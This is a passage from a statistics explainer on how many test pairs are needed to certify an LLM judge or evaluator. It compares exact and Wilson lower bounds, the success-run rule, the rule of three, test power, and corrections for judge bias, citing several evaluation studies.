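The error shrinks as the test gets longer. With 20 pairs, Wilson's bound exceeds one half at 14 correct, which random guessing reaches 5.8% of the time. The exact bound requires 15, which random guessing reaches 2.1% of the time. With 100 pairs, both methods require 59, but they can still differ at higher thresholds. For a threshold of 0.90, Wilson's bound certifies an evaluator with 95 correct out of 100, which an evaluator with an accuracy of exactly 0.90 reaches in 5.8% of tests. The exact bound requires 96, for an error rate of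 2.4%.

Skewness adds to the problem at high thresholds. When the true accuracy is near 100%, scores cluster at the top and trail off below, so their distribution isn't symmetrical like a normal curve. Brown and colleagues note that rounding causes more error than skewness in two-sided intervals, but that skewness can cause more in one-sided ones. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) also gives skewness as a reason why good one-sided intervals are harder to construct. Advice favouring Wilson's method for two-sided intervals therefore doesn't automatically apply to a certificate, which uses only the lower bound.

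### The case for Wilson's bound

Brown and colleagues compared about a dozen intervals by their length and their coverage, the share of repeated tests in which an interval contains the true value. They wanted coverage close to 95% but accepted somewhat lower coverage for some true values. Wilson's interval does very well by that standard, with average coverage close to 95% even in small samples, and its formula is simple. For 40 trials or fewer, they recommend either Wilson's interval or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval with a different prior. A one-sided Jeffreys bound is also above one half after three correct judgements.

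They call the exact interval "wastefully conservative", meaning that its coverage is often well above 95% and it is wider than it needs to be. As a result, the exact bound denies a certificate to some good evaluators that Wilson's bound would pass. In a test with 20 pairs, Wilson's bound requires 14 correct rankings and the exact bound requires 15. An evaluator with a true accuracy of 80% gets at least 14 right in 91% of tests, but at least 15 in only 80%. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for how much longer the exact interval is and how much larger a sample it needs.

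But Brown and colleagues make an exception for cases where coverage must never fall below the stated level. Certification is such a case, because a certificate must guarantee at most 5% false certifications. The traditional definition of a confidence interval also requires at least the stated coverage at every value of the parameter, according to *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* (Agresti and Min, 2001).

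A one-sided bound also has little unnecessary conservatism to remove. Brown and colleagues point out that better exact intervals exist, and Agresti and Min explain that inverting a single two-sided test gives less conservative intervals than inverting two one-sided tests at half the error rate each. That improvement comes from sharing the error rate between the two ends of the interval, so it does not apply to a certificate, which uses only the lower end.

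No fixed formula can improve on the exact lower bound and still keep the bound from being too high in more than 5% of tests, provided that its bound never falls as the score rises. Suppose a formula gave 0.67 for 17 out of 20, where the exact bound is 0.656. An evaluator with a true accuracy of 0.66 scores 17 or more in 5.4% of tests. The formula would give it a bound of at least 0.67 each time, so the bound would be too high in more than 5% of tests. The same argument rules out any increase at any other score.

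### Wilson's bound in recent AI research

Wilson's method is common in AI research and is often a reasonable choice. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses it to report how often benchmark tasks have some defect. Many of the observed rates are close to zero, where the Wald interval can shrink to a single point. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses it for the accuracy of reward models on pairs, including one group of only 47 pairs. Both papers describe measured rates, for which approximate coverage is good enough.

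*HealthCraft* (2026), a test environment for emergency medicine, prefers Wilson's interval to the exact one on the grounds that it is less conservative without being too permissive at around 200 trials. That is nearly right even for a one-sided test. With 200 pairs and a threshold of one half, Wilson's bound would have a 5.2% chance of certifying an evaluator that flips a coin.

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) uses one-sided Wilson bounds to certify clinical AI systems before deployment. The bounds test whether a system's accuracy meets a target on the cases it would accept automatically, in groups of 60 to 150 cases. With 60 cases and a target of one half or higher, a system whose true accuracy equals the target could pass up to about 7% of the time. This is only modestly above 5%, but simply computing the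 bound with a different function would have avoided the excess.

### One-sided and two-sided levels

A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, so its lower end is a one-sided 97.5% bound, with z = 1.96. A certificate concerns only the lower end, so the whole 5% can go there, which reduces z to 1.645. If the software reports only two-sided intervals, the tester should use the lower end of a 90% interval.

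Published "95% lower bounds" don't always follow this convention. In the rater test for the study of overstated novelty, Du and colleagues give a 95% lower bound of 0.9114 for a rater with 59 correct out of 60. Wilson's formula with z = 1.96 reproduces it:

(0.98333 + 0.03201 − 0.04554) / 1.06402 = 0.9114

The rater test was therefore stricter than a one-sided 95% test. The next table shows recalculated results for this test and for the earlier hypothetical rater who gets 42 of 48 decided pairs right.

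| Correct | Wilson, 97.5% | Exact, 97.5% | Wilson, 95% | Exact, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 of 60 | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.929 | 0.923 |
| 42 of 48 | 0.753 | 0.748 | 0.776 | 0.768 |

All the levels in the table are one-sided. For the rater with 59 out of 60, changing the level matters more than changing the formula, but the lower bound stays well above the pass mark of 0.75 either way. The rater with 42 out of 48 is closer to the pass mark. At the 97.5% level, this rater passes with Wilson's bound and fails with the exact one, while at the 95% level the rater passes with both. A tester who chose the formula or level after seeing the score could therefore decide whether this rater passes.

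### Exact bounds in current use

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) use exact one-sided bounds in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, which studies language-model judges that mark factual answers as right or wrong and may decline when they are uncertain. They look for cut-offs on the judge's uncertainty at which the exact upper bound on its error rate stays below a target, such as 20%. This is equivalent to keeping the lower bound on its accuracy above 80%. The guarantee covers only cut-offs chosen in advance. Because they search many combinations for the best one, they also report a stricter version that accounts for the search.

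Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICWORLD*, use exact bounds to decide whether to change the scoring instructions of a language model that grades student answers. Because an edit may fix some grading errors and introduce others, they test it on answers that were not used to choose it. For decisions such as whether an answer deserves more than a 3, they measure the share of wrong decisions that the edit corrects and the share of correct decisions that it makes wrong.

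They accept an edit only if the lower bound on its correction rate is at least 0.80 for the type of decision it targets and the upper bound on its rate of new errors is at most 0.08 for every type they check. They divide the permitted error probability equally among the bounds, so with one bound on corrections, three on new errors and a total of 5%, each bound gets 1.25%. Even an edit that corrects every wrong decision and introduces no errors then needs a sample of at least 20 wrong decisions of the targeted type and 53 correct decisions of each checked type.

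If the sample is too small for even a perfect result to pass, Pu and colleagues label the edit "unsupported" instead of rejecting it. The distinction matters for evaluators too. The exact 95% lower bound for four out of four is 0.47, so a test with four pairs can't certify any evaluator, and failing it is no evidence against one.

Pu and colleagues also compared this rule with one that used only the observed rates. On a set of student essays, the rule with bounds reduced the share of spoiled decisions from 7.8% to 3.2%, while agreement with human scores fell slightly, from 46.0 to 45.1 on a 100-point scale. The comparison favours the bounds, but another result is hard to reconcile with the rule. The edits their system selected for testing corrected only 16.2% of the targeted errors on average, so at most about a fifth of them could have corrected 80% or more. Either the rule rejected most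 edits, or they applied it less strictly than they describe.

### Which bound to use

For a certificate, the tester should use the exact one-sided 95% bound. It keeps the false certification rate at or below 5% for any number of pairs and any threshold, and no other fixed formula can give a higher bound without exceeding that rate for some evaluators. A single spreadsheet function computes it, so the simplicity of Wilson's formula is now only a small advantage. Wilson's interval is still a good choice for error bars on a chart of judge accuracies, where no decision depends on whether a bound exceeds a threshold. Hoeffding's bound is useful when the evaluator can receive partial credit and the exact method doesn't apply.

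The tester should choose the method, the confidence level and the number of pairs before the evaluator judges the first pair, and publish them with the score. A result reported as "17 of 20 correct, exact one-sided 95% lower bound 0.656" gives readers enough to check the calculation or repeat it at another confidence level.

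## How many correct judgements in a row are enough

An evaluator that makes no mistakes needs five judgements for its 95% lower confidence bound to exceed one half. A short formula gives the number needed for any confidence level and threshold.

After a perfect run of k pairs, the exact bound is α^(1/k), where α is the permitted error rate. It exceeds the threshold p0 when p0ᵏ is smaller than α. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(p0), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

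k > ln(α) / ln(p0)

For an error rate of 0.05 and a threshold of one half, the right-hand side is 2.996/0.693, or 4.32, and the next whole number is five. Each further correct judgement halves the probability that a guesser would have matched the run, so stricter confidence levels cost only a few more pairs:

| One-sided confidence level | Correct in a row to beat one half | How often a guesser achieves it |
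|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 6.25% |
| 95% | 5 | 3.1% |
| 97.5% | 6 | 1.6% |
| 99% | 7 | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.1% |

A tester who takes the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is working at the 97.5% level and needs six.

Higher thresholds cost far more. At the 95% level the runs are:

| Threshold | Correct in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 11 |
| 0.80 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 59 |
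| 0.99 | 299 |

These numbers are also the smallest test sizes that can certify an evaluator at each threshold, because a perfect score gives the highest bound possible for a test of a given size. A test with fewer than five pairs therefore can't certify an evaluator at any of these thresholds.

The run of five correct judgements has to start with the first pair of the test, since a guesser who judges enough pairs will eventually get five in a row. The tester can stop at the first mistake, because the evaluator has already failed.

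Quality engineers use the same formula to decide how many items to inspect, and call it the success-run theorem. Jose (2023) gives two standard cases: 22 items without a failure show with 90% confidence that at least 90% of the items conform, and 59 show with 95% confidence that at least 95% do. Because each case uses the same percentage twice, it is easy to confuse the confidence level with the threshold. Collins (2010) mixes them up in the summary of *Binomial Distribution*, a guide for statisticians at the US Army Research Laboratory, by claiming that 29 trials with no failures, or 46 with one, establish 95% reliability with 90% confidence. The calculations in the body of the guide show that these numbers establish 90% reliability with 95% confidence. Establishing 95% reliability with 90% confidence would take 45 trials with no failures or 77 with one.

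### What five out of five supports

The bound after five correct judgements out of five is 0.549, so the result supports the claim that the evaluator's accuracy on such pairs is above about 55%, but not that it is close to 100%. An evaluator that is right 60% of the time gets five in a row in 8% of tests, and one that is right 70% of the time does so in 17%. Amerine and Roessler's wine-tasting textbook *Wines* describes a judge whose accuracy is above one half as having "some sensory ability", which is about as much as anyone should conclude from five pairs.

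Five pairs can separate a good evaluator from a guesser much better than two good evaluators from each other. An evaluator with 90% accuracy is 19 times as likely as a guesser to judge all five correctly, but only 1.8 times as likely as an evaluator with 80% accuracy.

The bound rises to 0.741 after 10 correct judgements out of 10, 0.861 after 20, 0.905 after 30 and 0.970 after 100, but it never reaches 1. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the example of an event that happens in 0.5% of trials, which will be absent from about 0.7% of samples of 1,000 trials. Even a thousand correct judgements in a row would therefore not prove that an evaluator never errs.

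Requiring a short perfect run is a reasonable way to catch a broken judge before a longer study. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had each judge model score five clearly good and five clearly bad items for each of three datasets. A judge passed only if it never scored the bad item of a pair above the good one and gave at most one pair equal scores. If each good item is paired with one bad item, a judge that guessed and never gave equal scores would have a 1 in 32 chance of passing on one dataset and a 1 in 32,768 chance of passing on all three. The researchers allowed one retry, which roughly doubles these chances, though the second remains tiny. Passing the check therefore rules out guessing only on pairs that are easy to judge.

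Studies that validate judges also report perfect scores on small groups, which readers can easily mistake for near-perfect accuracy. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a human annotator checked a language model's verdicts on the explanations that judge models gave for their decisions. The annotator agreed with the model on all 17 explanations in the factual fabrication category, but on only 36 of 42 (86%) in the critical omission category. The lower bound for 17 out of 17 is 84%, which is below the observed rate for critical omission. If the six disagreements had been distributed at random among the 59 explanations, all six would have been in the critical omission category about 12% of the time. The figures are therefore weak evidence that the model handles fabrication better. The annotator could also see the model's verdicts, which the paper acknowledges may have inflated the agreement.

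*Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) reports a longer perfect run, in which GPT-5-mini marked answers to questions about medical images. The researchers sampled cases where its verdict differed from that of a simple text-matching program, and an annotator judged which was right. GPT-5-mini was right in all 49 cases from one dataset, which gives a lower bound of 0.94 on its accuracy. That bound applies only to cases where the two methods disagreed, and it assumes that the annotator, who was not a medical expert, made no mistakes.

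### Tests that allow some errors

Requiring a perfect run rejects many good evaluators, since one with 90% accuracy gets five out of five right only 59% of the time. A longer test can allow some errors and still keep the false certification rate below 5%.

Suppose the tester wants to allow two errors. With 10 pairs, there is one way to make no errors, 10 ways to make one and 45 ways to make two. That makes 56 of the 1,024 equally likely outcomes of 10 coin tosses, or 5.5%, which is slightly too many. With 11 pairs, the numbers are 1, 11 and 55, which add up to 67 of 2,048 outcomes, or 3.3%. The smallest test that allows two errors therefore has 11 pairs. The same calculation gives the other rows:

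| Errors allowed | Pairs in the test | Correct needed | How often a guesser passes | Lower bound for that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 0.549 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 3.5% | 0.529 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 | 3.3% | 0.530 |
| 3 | 13 | 10 | 4.6% | 0.505 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 3.8% | 0.516 |
| 5 | 18 | 13 | 4.8% | 0.502 |

The tester has to pick one row before the test begins.

The observed accuracy needed to pass falls from 100% with five pairs to 72% with 18, but the bound stays just above one half. Passing the 18-pair test with five errors is no stronger evidence of ranking ability than passing the five-pair test with none, and it gives a slightly lower bound.

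Nine and ten pairs are poor test lengths for beating one half, because they allow only one error, as eight pairs do. Any evaluator that passes with ten pairs would also have passed on the first eight, so the extra two can only make it fail. A tester who has ten pairs and only needs to show that the evaluator beats one half should use eight of them, or add an eleventh and allow two errors. Ten pairs can support a stronger claim, though, because nine correct out of ten gives a lower bound of 0.606, which also clears a threshold of 0.60.

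The Australian Wine Research Institute (AWRI) publishes instructions for a test of this kind, in which tasters say which of two wines is, for example, sweeter, and a chemical measurement has already established the answer. AWRI's *Paired Comparison* requires 7 correct out of 8, 12 out of 16 or 13 out of 18, as in the table above. It also lists 8 out of 9 and 9 out of 10, which likewise allow only one error. AWRI states that at least seven tasters are needed for a significant result at the 5% level. By the arithmetic above, five are enough if all five are correct, and seven out of seven would be significant at the 1% level.

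Each permitted error requires more additional pairs at higher thresholds. For a threshold of 0.90, Collins finds that the test needs 29 pairs with no errors, 46 with one and 61 with two. Each error therefore adds about 16 pairs, compared with two or three at a threshold of one half. An evaluator with an accuracy of exactly 0.90 makes few errors, so the test must include more pairs to give it enough chances to make them.

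Planning for no errors can underestimate how many trials a test needs. *KinyaMed* (2026), which works out sample sizes for testing on a medical dataset, calculates that 368 trials without the unwanted event are enough to show that its rate is below 1% at the two-sided 95% level. The one-sided level would need 299. But if the event's true rate is 0.5%, the test needs 2,470 trials to have a good chance of showing that the rate is below 1%.

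### The rule of three

Doctors face the same problem when an operation has produced no complications so far. In 1983, James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised a quick rule in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications.

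The rule follows from the formula for a perfect run. The lower bound on accuracy, 0.05^(1/n), equals e^(−2.996/n). When n is large, this is close to 1 − 2.996/n, so the upper bound on the failure rate is close to 2.996/n, which rounds to 3/n. For 100 correct judgements, the rule gives a lower bound on accuracy of 0.970, which matches the exact bound to three decimal places. For 30, it gives 0.900, while the exact bound is 0.905.

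The approximation is poor for short runs. For five out of five, the rule gives a lower bound of 0.40 where the exact bound is 0.549, so a tester using it would wrongly refuse to certify the evaluator. The rule's bound exceeds one half only after seven correct in a row. Eypasch and colleagues therefore restrict the rule to more than 30 trials. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Richard Browne proposed 3/(n + 1.7) instead, which is within 1% of the exact upper bound for n greater than three. For five out of five, it gives a lower bound of 0.552, which correctly certifies the evaluator but errs slightly in its favour.

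Bounds of this kind can mislead people who use them to compare options. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the rule of three is deliberately pessimistic, so mixing its results with ordinary estimates makes comparisons incoherent. Similarly, an evaluator that judges five out of five pairs correctly has a bound of 0.55, while one that judges 65 out of 100 correctly has a bound of 0.56. It would be a mistake to choose the second for its higher bound, which is due only to the larger number of pairs it judged. The first may well be much better, and a tester choosing between them should give both the same longer test.

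### Tests that find no harmful outputs

Red-teamers test AI models with prompts designed to provoke harmful outputs, and often report that none occurred. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the formula for a perfect run to such reports, counting harmless outputs instead of correct judgements. To rule out a harm rate of 1% at the 95% level, the tester needs 299 prompts without a harmful output, and to rule out a rate of 0.1%, 2,995. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) also arrives at 2,995, for false alarms by software that detects AI-written text, and adds that a further audit could still find errors.

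AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model produces no harmful outputs on them, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%. This result is useful evidence against a harm rate of 1%, at which it would occur only 0.5% of the time. It barely helps distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because it would occur 59% of the time at the first rate and 77% at the second.

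Kaur concludes that benchmarks of this size can certify models against common harms but not rare ones, and that developers should publish the upper bound instead of reporting only that they observed no harmful outputs. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the prompts are independent, and Kaur notes that many are variations on a few templates. The bound also covers only prompts like those in the test. On one measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts that Kaur examined had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to real users' queries. Deliberate attacks may resemble the benchmarks more closely, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to test this.

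## Choosing the threshold and the sample size

A certificate against a threshold of one half shows that an evaluator does better than chance. Whether that is good enough depends on how people will use its verdicts.

Suppose a judge model picks the best of sixteen answers in a knockout tournament. The best answer has to win four comparisons, so if the judge ranks each pair correctly with probability p, it picks the best answer with probability p⁴. This is 13% for an accuracy of 0.6, 41% for 0.8 and 66% for 0.9, compared with 6% for picking at random. A developer who wants the judge to pick the best answer at least half the time needs an accuracy of about 0.84, and should test the judge against that threshold. This threshold may be too low, because later rounds tend to compare answers that are closer in quality.

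If a judge will replace human reviewers who rank 80% of pairs correctly, the natural threshold is 0.80, or somewhat lower if the savings are worth some extra mistakes. When researchers instead use a judge to compare two systems, they average many verdicts, so any single mistake matters little. The threshold depends on how many comparisons they can run.

### How errors shrink the gap between two systems

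Suppose systems A and B answer the same prompts, and A's answer is truly better on a share w of them. An evaluator picks the better answer with probability p, whichever system wrote it. Its errors then affect the result in the same way as random errors in a key, so the share of prompts on which it chooses A is, on average,

w′ = wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)

The true gap between the systems' win rates is w − (1 − w), or 2w − 1. Doubling the equation above and subtracting one gives the observed gap:

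2w′ − 1 = (2p − 1)(2w − 1)

An evaluator with an accuracy of 0.7 multiplies the gap between A's and B's win rates by 0.4. If A really wins 60% of prompts and B wins 40%, the evaluator will report about 54% and 46%. The order is still right, but the smaller gap is harder to tell apart from a tie.

The number of comparisons needed to detect a gap is roughly proportional to one over the square of the gap, so the evaluator's errors multiply that number by about 1/(2p − 1)². The last column below gives the approximate number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of showing that a system with a true win rate of 60% is ahead, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

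| Evaluator's accuracy | Observed win rate | Comparisons multiplied by | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 60% | 1 | 150 |
| 0.90 | 58% | 1.6 | 240 |
| 0.80 | 56% | 2.8 | 430 |
| 0.70 | 54% | 6.25 | 960 |
| 0.60 | 52% | 25 | 3,900 |
| 0.55 | 51% | 100 | 15,500 |

Researchers can turn a budget into a threshold in the same way. If they can collect k times as many comparisons as a perfect evaluator would need, their evaluator needs an accuracy of at least ½(1 + 1/√k). That is 0.85 for twice as many comparisons, 0.75 for four times as many and 0.60 for 25 times as many.

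The judgements may be cheap. Han and Kim paid about $157 for some 60,000 of them. Finding enough suitable prompts and running both systems on them often costs more.

### When errors average out

Researchers with a limited number of judgements can either judge many prompts once each or judge fewer prompts several times and take the majority verdict. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that it is best to collect a single label on more examples when using noisy labels to find the more accurate of two binary classifiers.

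Suppose researchers can collect 300 independent judgements, each with an accuracy of 0.7. By the shrinkage formula, they learn more from judging 300 prompts once than from judging 100 prompts three times. Judging 300 prompts once gives as much information as 48 perfect judgements (300 × 0.4²). A majority of three judgements is right 78.4% of the time, so judging 100 prompts three times gives as much information as about 32 perfect judgements (100 × 0.568²). Repeating a judgement helps even less if the evaluator tends to repeat its mistakes.

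A blog post from TensorZero, which makes tools for building AI agents, shows the effect of averaging. In *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, Mishler tested 25 variants of an agent on each of five tasks, 50 times per variant, and a program measured how well each attempt went. On the word game Wordle, an evaluator's scores for individual attempts by the same variant had a correlation of only 0.41 with success. When its scores were averaged for each variant, the correlation was 0.96, and it picked the better of two variants 87% of the time. On two other tasks it did so only 64% of the time.

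The company has an interest in the result, and correlations of this kind can make an evaluator look better than it is. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that a high correlation is easier to achieve with many systems of very different quality, even if the judge can't separate the best ones. But researchers usually want to compare a few strong systems or small variations of one system.

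### When more comparisons don't help

The shrinkage formula assumes that the evaluator is equally accurate whichever system wrote the better answer. Suppose it picks A's answer 90% of the time when A's is better, but picks B's only 70% of the time when B's is better, perhaps because it is biased towards A's style. If B's answers are better on 55% of prompts, the evaluator's overall accuracy is 79% (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.7), but it chooses A, the worse system, on 57% of prompts (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.3).

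The worse system would win a majority in about 90% of such studies with 100 prompts, and in almost all of them with 1,000. Averaging removes the randomness in the verdicts but not the evaluator's bias toward A, so a larger study only increases confidence in the wrong answer. A test of overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, since 79% is far above 50%.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that scoring models with an accurate judge can change their ranking. The researchers replaced the correct answers in MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, with a judge model's answers. In one test, GPT-4, which was right on 84% of the questions, judged Claude Sonnet and fictitious improved versions of it, made by correcting some of Sonnet's wrong answers. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79%, judged the ten best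 models on a public leaderboard in July 2024. The ranking changed substantially in both tests.

Suppose, for example, that a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Models X and Y both get those 80 right, but X gets 5 more right and Y gets 15 more. When the models are scored against the judge's answers, X scores 95 because it agrees with the judge on those 80 questions and on the 15 that both get wrong. Y scores only 85, although it is the better model, because it shares only 5 of the judge's mistakes. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking always reverses when binary classifiers are right wherever the judge is right and also on some questions that it gets wrong.

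This design is harsher on a judge than most uses are. A judge that reads two answers side by side may recognise that one is better even if it couldn't have produced that answer. Llama 3 70B was also one of the ten models, and a model scored against its own answers gets full marks. But Dorner and colleagues note that in earlier research on MT-Bench, where judges do read the answers, the judges also failed to preserve the order of the best models consistently, although they agreed with experts 85% of the time.

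They also calculate that if a judge's scores agree with the true scores on a share r of outputs, its bias for or against any one system can be as large as 1 − r. Without further assumptions, two systems are certain to be ranked correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). With 90% agreement that is 20 percentage points, while leading models often differ by only a few. This is the worst case, in which all of the judge's errors on one system favour it and all of its errors on the other count against it.

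### How often judges favour particular systems

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes judge models that may favour longer answers or answers they wrote themselves. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that a preference for heavily formatted text could disadvantage some models. It also warns that the preference for length differs between families of judge models, so a correction made for one judge may not work for another.

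A judge's preferences can exaggerate a real difference between models without reversing it. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) examined pairs of mathematical solutions, one correct and one wrong, and found that judges favoured the models that were better at the task overall. Such a judge would usually rank the better model first but overstate its lead.

The best recent evidence on system comparisons comes from *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026). Han and Kim used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for one of two anonymous models' answers. Five judge models compared each pair of answers in both orders. The rank correlation between the judges' and the voters' rankings of nine systems ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

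They also looked at 23 pairs of systems with a clear gap in the human votes, and measured how many verdicts each judge needed to name the voters' favourite in at least 95% of repeated samples:

| Judge | Agreement with single votes (kappa) | 25 verdicts enough | 50 or 100 needed | Not reached with up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
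| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Human votes | – | 15 | 8 | 0 |

Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, so the judges' values mean that all of them often disagreed with individual voters. Haiku and Flash-Lite still named the voters' favourite in almost every pair from 25 verdicts, even though identifying it from the votes sometimes took more than 25. Sonnet agreed with individual votes almost as often as Haiku did, but it failed to name the favourite in six pairs.

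The difference seems to come from which systems the judges favoured. Sonnet, Opus and Luna all rated Anthropic's systems higher than the voters did, and the voters had put those systems in the last three places. Haiku and Flash-Lite favoured Google's and OpenAI's systems, which the voters had put in the first four places. The pattern for Haiku and Flash-Lite may not be favouritism, since a judge that was less noisy than individual voters would also give the voters' favourites a larger lead.

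The study measures agreement with voters' preferences, which may differ from quality. Opus and Sonnet may have given more weight to correctness than casual voters do, though Han and Kim did not test this. Luna's result may also be due to running with reasoning turned off.

Using several judges did not solve the problem. A majority vote of all five had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the voters, lower than that of either of the best two judges. Han and Kim also tried accepting a conclusion only if low-cost judges from two different companies both reached it. When one of the two was Luna, this removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree removed no wrong conclusions, because each had only one and it was the same.

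### Checking and correcting for bias

To check whether an evaluator is biased towards one of two systems, A and B, a tester can pair their outputs and measure accuracy separately on pairs where A's output is better and pairs where B's is better. Requiring both accuracies to clear the threshold p0 is safer than testing their average, but it doesn't rule out a wrong ranking. In the worst case, the evaluator is always right when the weaker system's output is better, but right only with probability p0 when the stronger system's is. It will then favour the stronger system only if that system's output is better on more than 1/(2p0) of prompts, which is 67% for a threshold of 0.75 and 56% for 0.90.

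The tester can also use the two accuracies to correct the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this for judges that mark single answers as correct or incorrect, and the same algebra works for pairs. If pA and pB are the accuracies on pairs where A and B are better, the estimate of A's true win rate is

w = (w′ + pB − 1) / (pA + pB − 1)

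In the earlier example, this gives (0.57 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.45, the correct value. When the two accuracies are equal, the formula reverses the shrinkage by a factor of 2p − 1.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of pA and pB, which require pairs with a key. In an example from Lee and colleagues with the same accuracies, 0.9 and 0.7, a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 labelled examples, even with unlimited unlabelled ones. Dorner and colleagues prove a more general limit for estimating a single system's score. If the judge's agreement with the true scores is no higher than the system's own score, no unbiased method can more than halve the number of true labels needed. A judge therefore can't replace most of the human labels for the newest and strongest systems.

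Thresholds need the same correction when a judge supplies the labels. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether a system's failure rate is below a tolerated level. Suppose that level is 25%, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of acceptable outputs. A system that fails 25% of the time will then appear to fail 30% of the time (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75), so the threshold for the judge's labels should be 30%. Their method also allows for uncertainty in the judge's two error rates. With 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, it detects good systems more often than a test using the human labels alone if the judge is accurate enough, but less often if the judge is weaker.

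### How many test pairs to use

The exact bound limits how often a poor evaluator passes. The tester also wants a good evaluator to have a high chance of passing, and this chance is called the power of the test. In the five-pair test, an evaluator with a true accuracy of 0.8 has only a 33% chance of passing (0.8⁵).

To calculate the power of a longer test, the tester first finds how many errors the test allows. With 18 pairs and a threshold of one half, the limit is five. The power is the probability that the evaluator makes at most five errors. At a true accuracy of 0.8, the probabilities of making zero to five errors are 1.8%, 8.1%, 17.2%, 23.0%, 21.5% and 15.1%, which add up to 86.7%.

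The next table gives the shortest test with at least 80% power against a threshold of one half:

| True accuracy | Pairs | Correct needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8 | 7 | 81.3% |
| 0.80 | 18 | 13 | 86.7% |
| 0.70 | 37 | 24 | 80.7% |
| 0.60 | 158 | 90 | 80.6% |
| 0.55 | 620 | 331 | 80.2% |

For 90% power, the first three rows would need 11, 23 and 53 pairs. A normal approximation gives a quick estimate for other cases:

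n ≈ [(1.645√(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.842√(p(1 − p))) / (p − p0)]²

Here 0.842 is the 80th percentile of the standard normal distribution. The formula gives 152 pairs for an accuracy of 0.60 and 616 for 0.55, slightly fewer than the exact test needs.

The denominator shows that the margin between the true accuracy and the threshold matters most. The next table shows what it costs to raise the threshold for an evaluator whose true accuracy is 0.90:

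| Threshold | Pairs | Correct needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 | 7 | 81% |
| 0.60 | 14 | 12 | 84% |
| 0.70 | 28 | 24 | 86% |
| 0.75 | 45 | 39 | 84% |
| 0.80 | 82 | 72 | 81% |

An evaluator with a true accuracy of 0.80 would need about 440 pairs to clear a threshold of 0.75.

### Why adding a pair can reduce the power

Power doesn't rise smoothly with the number of pairs. For an evaluator with a true accuracy of 0.8 and a threshold of one half, it goes up and down:

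| Pairs | Errors allowed | How often a guesser passes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3 | 4.6% | 74.7% |
| 14 | 3 | 2.9% | 69.8% |
| 15 | 3 | 1.8% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 4 | 3.8% | 79.8% |
| 17 | 4 | 2.5% | 75.8% |
| 18 | 5 | 4.8% | 86.7% |
| 19 | 5 | 3.2% | 83.7% |
| 20 | 5 | 2.1% | 80.4% |

Adding a 14th or 15th pair doesn't raise the number of errors allowed, so it can only lower the evaluator's chance of passing, like the ninth and tenth pairs in the shorter tests. With 16 pairs, the test can allow a fourth error, and its power rises sharply.

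Because of these steps, adding pairs to a test that has 80% power can bring its power below 80%. For an evaluator with an accuracy of 0.7, the test has 80.7% power with 37 pairs but 74.0% with 39. The tester should therefore calculate the power for the exact number of pairs in the test.

### Certifying several kinds of pair

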